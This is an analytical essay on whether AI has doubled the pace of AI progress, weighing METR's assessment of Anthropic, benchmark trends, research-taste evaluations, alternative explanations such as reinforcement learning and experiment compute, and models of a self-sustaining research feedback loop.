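Researchers can also measure what models do by themselves. In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the update's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

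AI models do much worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in the time horizon is more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but plausible errors could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

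The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty increases more regularly with human time, so this is less of a problem for recent models.

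Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection, that success on test tasks doesn't carry over to real work. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models on 1 September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own agents imply task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, at the same success rate. Some of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

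A horizon based on real requests can also be misleadingly short. If more than a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague to complete, no agent can reach 80 per cent success. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the criticisms of his essay. A single horizon also does not show how success varies by kind of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail most complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models. Labour uplift depends on how much time researchers used to spend on each kind of task.

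Choosing experiments is the skill that most sceptics expect AI to lack. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding, using 20 models and eight research problems, including selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then chose the next one, continuing until it had used 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work with the same coding agent and limits. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

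The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, so it could typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, including the coding agent and the chip, while an attempt by a human expert cost about $9,100.

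Newer models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but the quality of the best answer they reach by the end has kept doubling about every 15 months. The three-month doubling is the better guide to progress if research mostly needs many adequate answers quickly, and the 15-month doubling is better if research depends on finding answers that nobody else can.

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model submissions for originality and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the human submissions either, almost three-quarters of which just combined existing methods. The problems may not have required invention. The strongest experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment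 to check the result.

Real research also seldom comes with a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. The comparison with the experts may also be unfair to the models, because the experts always had the scores.

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts and 50 per cent for random guessing. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed.

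### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each normally contribute one unit of progress a year, or two units together. Doubling that pace would mean four units a year. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, it still contributes one unit, so algorithms must improve three times as fast to supply the other three.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the opening example, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour.

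More generally, let *a* be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and *b* the elasticity of discovery with respect to labour. Doubling the pace of progress then takes a labour uplift of (1 + 1/*a*)^(1/*b*). The table shows how much the required uplift depends on *a* and *b*.

| Share of normal progress from algorithms | How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour uplift if the elasticity is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.7 |
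|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.5x | 21x | 6x | 4x |
| Half | 3x | 39x | 9x | 5x |
| Two-fifths | 3.5x | 65x | 12x | 6x |

Cotra's range of 4x to 9x assumes an elasticity of 0.5. It starts below the 6x in the first row because she allowed for the possibility that AI had less than doubled the pace. The elasticity matters far more than the share. Someone who thinks experiments are the main constraint, and therefore uses 0.3, would need to see an uplift of more than 20x to believe that AI labour alone had doubled the pace.

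Forecasters sometimes leave out the first step, converting uplift into research speed. Kwa, using weights suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, calculates that an uplift of about 3.5x would double research speed. Overall progress also depends on training compute. If compute supplies half of normal progress and grows no faster than before, the same weights imply that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 7.4x.

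Uplift in these calculations measures how much faster researchers work, not how many workers are added. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten people or ten agents gets less done than that, so OpenAI's three days of agent work for each day of human work don't imply a 4x uplift.

The next table reverses the conversion to show the pace that the estimates of uplift imply. It assumes that algorithms supply half of normal progress.

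| Evidence | Labour uplift | Pace if the elasticity is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers, from August 2025 | 1.2x | Under 1.1x | Under 1.1x | Under 1.1x |
| Kwa's estimate from code output, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4x | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12x | 1.6x | 2.2x | 3.3x |

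The first row treats open-source programming as AI research, which is generous when people still had to do most of the research themselves. The middle rows help explain how two seemingly contradictory statements from Anthropic could both be true. Its staff reported an uplift of 4x in March, but in April the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the effect of AI on overall progress "well short of" a doubling. The card also described the speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

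In the last row, METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled by October fits an uplift of 12x if the elasticity is close to 0.5. This check is useful but loose, because an uplift of 8x, after correcting for the overestimate in the 2025 trial, would still give a pace of 1.9x.

Doubling the pace of progress would take a smaller labour uplift if AI also made better use of chips. TasteVal's efficiency figure applies to experiment compute, so a 2.3x gain would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. With equal weights, the labour uplift needed would fall from 9x to about 4x. If the 2.3x multiplier halved on messier problems, the uplift needed would be almost 8x. Both requirements may be too low, because TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design their experiments, while researchers at AI companies already do.

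All of these figures are for reaching a doubled pace, and sustaining it gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose the combined supply of labour and experiment compute normally has to grow by half each year to keep algorithms improving at their usual rate. If algorithms improve three times as fast, researchers use up three years' worth of easy ideas in one, and the supply must grow about 3.4-fold in that year. Ordinary hiring and new chips provide only the usual 1.5-fold growth, so AI has to make up the difference. With equal weights on labour and compute, a labour uplift that started at 9x would have to reach 13.5x after three months and about 46x after a year to hold the pace at double.

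## Has progress at a leading AI company doubled, and did AI cause it?

The best evidence that the pace of AI progress has doubled comes from a single company. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before and that AI is now the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion against a published chart of test scores, but the second rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish.

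### How METR measured the pace

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. As Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

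METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, which it dated by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them.

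Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume, for example, how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and other assumptions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The chart alone therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

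The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to real progress.

METR's overall judgement of about 2x also draws on the interviews and on unpublished data. The team was not unanimous, and it would not be surprised by any value from 1.3x to 3x, a range that includes both modest and dramatic speed-ups. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that somebody can grade. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to other work.

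The evaluators don't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the additional progress, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8x. Multiplying the causes instead of adding them gives 1.74x, close to the 1.7x that the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts. METR is more confident that AI causes most of the acceleration than it is in the 80 per cent figure. If AI causes just over half, it alone has raised the pace to only about 1.5x.

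METR's 80 per cent refers to October 2026, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's models would also have improved faster if the company had increased its training compute more quickly than before. This explanation was relatively easy to check. METR saw figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration. Training compute still contributed to progress, but no more than its usual growth would predict.

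That leaves several other possible causes, including more staff, better data, new training methods and more compute for experiments. Anthropic employees disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

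Hiring alone is unlikely to double the pace of progress. Suppose Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its earlier growth would have led to, all as productive as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and algorithms account for half of normal progress, the pace would rise to only about 1.2x. The effect would probably be smaller still, because new people need training and large teams need coordination.

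The staff poll that gave an average speed-up of about twelvefold is weak support for either side. Employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR also found that AI can't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. For now, METR mainly claims that AI makes human researchers much faster.

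### The evidence behind the black bars

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material and list the kinds of evidence involved, which include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

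Despite these gaps, outsiders can test METR's conclusion that progress accelerated by fitting other lines to the AECI scores, as several people have done. They have no similar way to test the 80 per cent figure. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI is mostly responsible for the acceleration.

METR's guess deserves some weight because METR has access to better evidence. But the hidden evidence may not settle the question, since METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A reader who could see all of it might still not know whether the right figure was 80 per cent or 50.

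Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, gave the same reason but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

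METR's access also revealed how differently Anthropic had described the speed-up in public and in private. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (14 August 2026), the public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

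METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That version also said it was "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall.

The public sentence was accurate if you take the central estimate of 1.97 literally. But no measurement in this area can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader told only "less than two" might reasonably imagine 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But there could still be a substantial chance that the true figure was above two, and the public version didn't convey that.

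METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, it had criticised the argument in an earlier risk report for missing that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

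The August figures show that Anthropic had privately reached nearly the same number as METR before METR's investigation had properly begun. But because the figures came from Anthropic, they don't independently confirm METR's result.

### A late boost from reinforcement learning

The best-developed alternative to METR's account is that Anthropic discovered how to use reinforcement learning (RL) on a large scale in 2025, as OpenAI had in 2024. In RL, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. OpenAI and others used large-scale RL to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

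nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024, responded to METR's report by comparing the two companies' scores on the public ECI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. Its models then led the field, so the record score for the whole industry sped up too. Anthropic's scores showed no change at that time. They began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up.

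nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with the acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough. If they had caused a second doubling in 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. The simplest explanation is that both got the same boost from RL, and that Anthropic got it about a year later.

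Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports the first half of this argument. It examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well they predicted later models' results. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

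Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. So the whole frontier sped up, but in 2024, when agents could contribute little to research.

This evidence is weaker against a second acceleration. Several curves that steepen continuously also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate. The analysis also appeared six months before the period that matters most for METR's 80 per cent figure.

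A boost to the frontier in 2024 could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI's pace was already high for much of that period because reasoning models had arrived, whereas Anthropic, according to nostalgebraist, didn't get the boost until after the baseline ended.

Given what METR concedes about late 2025, RL may have started the acceleration. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. METR saw internal data on RL and on how much compute each kind of training used, and still concluded that AI had become the main cause by October. But a boost from RL can also last, as it did at OpenAI, where scores kept rising at the faster rate. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured another cause, which the published report redacts and describes only as a "non-AI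 factor".

Anthropic's earlier statements make it hard to believe that AI caused the speed-up from the start. The staff survey in March 2026 and the Mythos Preview system card in April both suggested that AI was speeding up progress by well under 2x. If progress had already been almost twice as fast since October 2025, something other than AI must have caused a good part of the increase.

METR's straight line implies that the pace stayed the same throughout the year. If AI's contribution grew during that time, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate. A one-off gain from RL could have faded this way, but matching AI's growth so closely would be a coincidence. It seems more likely that the pace rose during the year, and that the line averages a slower start and a faster finish.

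The two explanations also make different predictions. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an earlier essay in the debate, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of training compute and companies could no longer increase RL compute as quickly.

That slowdown had not happened by late November. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year, the same rate as in the essay. This counts against the idea that the RL boost has run out, but it isn't evidence of a second acceleration. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and because a trend fitted over a long period could hide a recent change.

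### One big jump at Mythos

Model size is another possible explanation. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, which used to be its largest. A bigger model can produce a sudden jump in scores, and a trend line drawn through that jump will look steep even if progress before and after it was no faster than usual.

Mowshowitz considers a one-off jump a valid reading of the public models alone, though he always doubted it. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. After a one-off jump, progress should have returned to its old rate, but their scores kept climbing quickly after the first Mythos model. The system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the estimated acceleration at about 1.7, and adding the newest of the unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

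Progress could still have included both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. In a version with a jump at Mythos, the later models still improved 1.63 times as fast as the earlier ones. The figure is 1.69 if the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it.

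dprkay's own conclusion is that the pace has now roughly doubled, but that it was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. This fits the staff surveys better than a constant doubling since October 2025. It is also more worrying for anyone who fears a runaway, because it means that progress was still speeding up.

| Analysis | How much faster scores rise than before |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
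| METR, other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4x |
| Haiku system card, before the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69x |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. dprkay's baseline runs up to Mythos, so it includes some models from after October 2025 and may already contain part of the acceleration. The chart also has few models, and their scores are uncertain. dprkay accepts that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

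On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's recent Opus models gain almost 35 points a year, while its larger Mythos models gain 27 to 29. Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both trends continued. One possible explanation for Opus's faster gains is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Opus would then be catching up with a model that already exists, and its trend would flatten once it got close. Measuring the pace from Opus alone would overestimate how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

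### More chips for experiments

Chips could also have sped up progress in a way other than faster growth in training compute, because Anthropic uses them to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers can suddenly test many more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing.

His calculation uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and nothing else changes, discovery speeds up by 3^0.55, or about 1.8x. If the company also triples experiment compute beyond its usual growth, discovery speeds up by 3x.

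With these weights, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect and compute for 45 per cent. If the two together explain METR's 80 per cent, AI's direct share falls to 44 per cent. Tadepalli also puts that share below half.

On these weights, researchers' labour alone would need an uplift of about 7.4x to double the pace of progress. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, 3x would be enough, which is close to the 2.5x that Kwa estimates from the growth in Anthropic's code. In that case, Cotra's 10x would be far too high.

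Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that Anthropic acted on them. Anthropic was also training larger models and serving more customers, so it may not have had enough chips to spare for additional experiments.

The answer also depends on what counts as AI causing progress. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments. By that standard, AI caused the gains from both. Tadepalli notes that the split between the two still matters for policy, because limits on experiment compute would slow research more if compute accounted for much of the speed-up.

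### Better models or better scores

All of these explanations assume that the scores reflect real ability. The scores could be misleading if companies train their models for the tests, or if the models become too good for the tests to distinguish between them.

Training for benchmarks could explain the acceleration in late 2025 only if Anthropic started doing more of it around then. If Anthropic had always done it to the same extent, its scores would be too high throughout, but they would rise at about the right rate. The shift to RL could have caused such an increase without any intention to game the tests, because RL trains models on the kinds of checkable problems that benchmarks contain.

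The acceleration doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's choice of tests, since nostalgebraist also finds it in the public ECI. But it may not extend to every kind of work. In Epoch AI's study, the three measures that accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign that reasoning models had sped up progress. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL hasn't concentrated on that sort of work. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

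Saturation is harder to allow for. Suppose one model gets 96 questions out of 100 right and its successor gets 98. The successor may be slightly better or much better, depending on how hard one assumes the last few questions are. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which helps explain why different assumptions about task difficulty could give such different estimates of the pace.

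Benchmark makers respond by writing harder tests, but this can also distort the trend. dprkay suggests that an index like the ECI may tend to produce straight lines because people design new tests around what current models can almost do. If so, the index could hide an acceleration as easily as exaggerate one.

None of this makes it likely that Anthropic's progress is an illusion. Better scores on programming and checkable research tasks are evidence of progress in the skills that would help the company build its next model, but much weaker evidence of progress in the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

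### Signs of the same thing at OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only one company. If AI agents caused that company's progress to accelerate, other companies that use them heavily should have accelerated too. OpenAI is the obvious company to check, because by mid-August its agents were doing about three times as much work as its research staff.

Most of what OpenAI has published describes how much its agents do rather than how fast its models improve. dprkay reads one OpenAI chart as showing that the heaviest users' spending on agents doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day at public prices. Spending can't keep doubling at that rate for long, even if OpenAI's cost is a tenth of that.

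Public scores offer a more direct comparison. nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at OpenAI, in 2024. This counts against the view that agents have doubled the pace everywhere, but only weakly, because of the timing. As recently as May, OpenAI's agents were doing less work than its researchers. dprkay guesses that pre-training improvements take three to six months to reach finished models, so much of the benefit from this summer's agents would not have appeared by early November.

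Google's progress is harder to judge because Epoch AI's published trends combine its models with other companies' models. Naam used Google's data on its own agents to estimate the length of tasks they can complete, but that data gives little indication of how quickly Google's models are improving.

If OpenAI's progress sped up a second time, in models trained after its agents took over much of the work, that would be good evidence for METR's explanation. OpenAI already got its boost from reasoning models, so a late discovery of RL could not explain a second acceleration. If OpenAI's models instead kept improving at the rate they reached in 2024, despite a huge increase in agent work, Anthropic's doubling would look much more like catching up.

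## Will the speed-up feed itself, or run into limits?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not rise further. It can keep rising only if AI speeds up research by more than the shrinking supply of easy ideas slows it down. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research was about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep speeding up even if human staff and compute stopped growing.

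### Why research normally slows down

They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a common version of it, applied to AI:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *A* is the efficiency researchers have already reached. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

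Suppose both exponents are 1, and a team of 100 doubles efficiency in a year. The same team then needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company has to double its staff every year. Economists have found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has also taken more and more research.

Dividing λ by β gives the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

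### Adding AI to the loop

In Jones's model, somebody has to keep hiring. AI could supply the extra effort instead, because better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models do more of the research. Acceleration then sustains itself if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Suppose the return to research is 1, so that a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency makes further progress 1 per cent harder. If the improved model adds more than 1 per cent to research effort, the pace of progress rises. If it adds less, the pace falls unless the company also hires people or buys chips.

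Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experiment compute.

For the last of the three numbers, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Tenfold growth in training compute has come with a gain of about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. A 1 per cent improvement in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points. They measure capability as *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the ECI score, so those 0.065 points raise capability by about 6.5 per cent, which makes the response 6.5.

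The response of research effort to capability is much harder to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the whole calculation is:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

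The loop would reach 1 if each point made research about 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate the loop would have reached 1 at Anthropic if switching to Opus 4.8 had made the company's research that much more productive.

The difference between 9 and 15 per cent compounds. Over 15 points, research effort would grow by a factor of about 3.9 (*e*^(0.09 × 15)) at the estimated rate and about 10 (*e*^(0.154 × 15)) at the threshold. The threshold figure is tenfold because a tenfold gain in efficiency brings 15 points and, with a return of 1, makes further progress ten times as hard.

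A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, the overall pace would be about 1.75 times normal. A pace close to METR's estimate therefore doesn't imply that the loop can sustain itself.

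The condition also leaves out the money that better models earn. Cunningham and colleagues add the loops in which sales pay for chips and data, and the condition then becomes that the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1. If the research loop supplies 0.6, the economic loops need to supply only a little more than 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of how strong the economic loops are, and they work more slowly because a company has to sell the model and install the chips first.

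### How far to trust the 0.6

The response of research effort to capability is the least certain of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. They also treat that uplift as growth in total research effort, although it describes only labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour grew fourfold, total effort doubled. Effort then rises by about 4 per cent per point of capability, and the loop's strength falls to 0.3. Naam, drawing on the same model, put the strength at only a tenth to a fifth of what is needed.

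But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. If uplift was only 1.25x after the first eight points, the last eight multiplied it by 3.2, or about 14.5 per cent a point, which is almost at the threshold.

Uplift can also rise quickly just because capability jumps, even if each point of capability adds no more uplift than before. In the surveys behind the AI Futures Project's August forecast, coding uplift in excess of 1x doubled about every two months. The Project lengthened that doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview had scored above Anthropic's long-term trend.

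A different estimate of the return to research could change the answer by itself. Some estimates put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the loop's strength about 1.2, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold figure, from a 2024 study, partly because it covers a similar period to their estimates of research inputs.

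The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three, since ECI scores have risen steadily with training compute over a very wide range. But most of the training compute data is from before 2025.

METR's November findings are mainly relevant to the first two numbers. If AI caused most of the acceleration, a given gain in capability has recently added more to research than the average suggests. Lifland and colleagues reached this conclusion and used it to project when AI will replace human researchers, but not to recalculate the condition.

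The doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that the return to research has risen. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, which works only while both grow steadily, and inputs have recently grown much faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs grew much more than progress did, the return could even have fallen.

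### If AI did all the research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after full automation. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. The last two numbers in the condition would then multiply to 1, so whether the condition is met would depend only on the return to research.

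A study they cite, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimated this return at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, for a return of about 1.4. At that return, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes four and a half months. The other rows in the table apply the same method to lower returns.

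| Return to research | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | About 2 weeks | About 17 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | About 3.4 years |
| 0.8 (λ = 1, β = 1.25) | 4.5 months | 18 months | About 7.4 years |

In the top row, the pace rises more than tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. In the bottom row, full automation still makes efficiency 512 times greater, but the gains come more and more slowly.

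The evidence doesn't rule out any of these rows. For two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent interval includes returns well below 1, and one of those intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues suspect the estimates may be too high, because the number of chips was growing during the years covered and may explain some of the progress credited to better methods. The estimates may also be too low, because they mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area.

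Counting AI researchers only by number is also a problem, because a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. If so, making AI cheaper to run adds less than it does in the model, and making it more capable may add more.

Chan and colleagues write that the gains from the newest systems are "likely approaching" the threshold for an explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a second estimate. Their co-author Davidson and Thomas Houlden had earlier given about a 60 per cent chance, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

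Many of these models leave out the possibility that a shortage of chips will hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but not when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the explosion.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A researcher with more time to think can design better experiments and drop weak ideas before testing them. But thinking may not be enough to show whether a new method works, and then every researcher has to wait for chips to test it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research output, however much labour is added.

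The table shows how much extra labour raises research output when the number of chips stays the same, assuming labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

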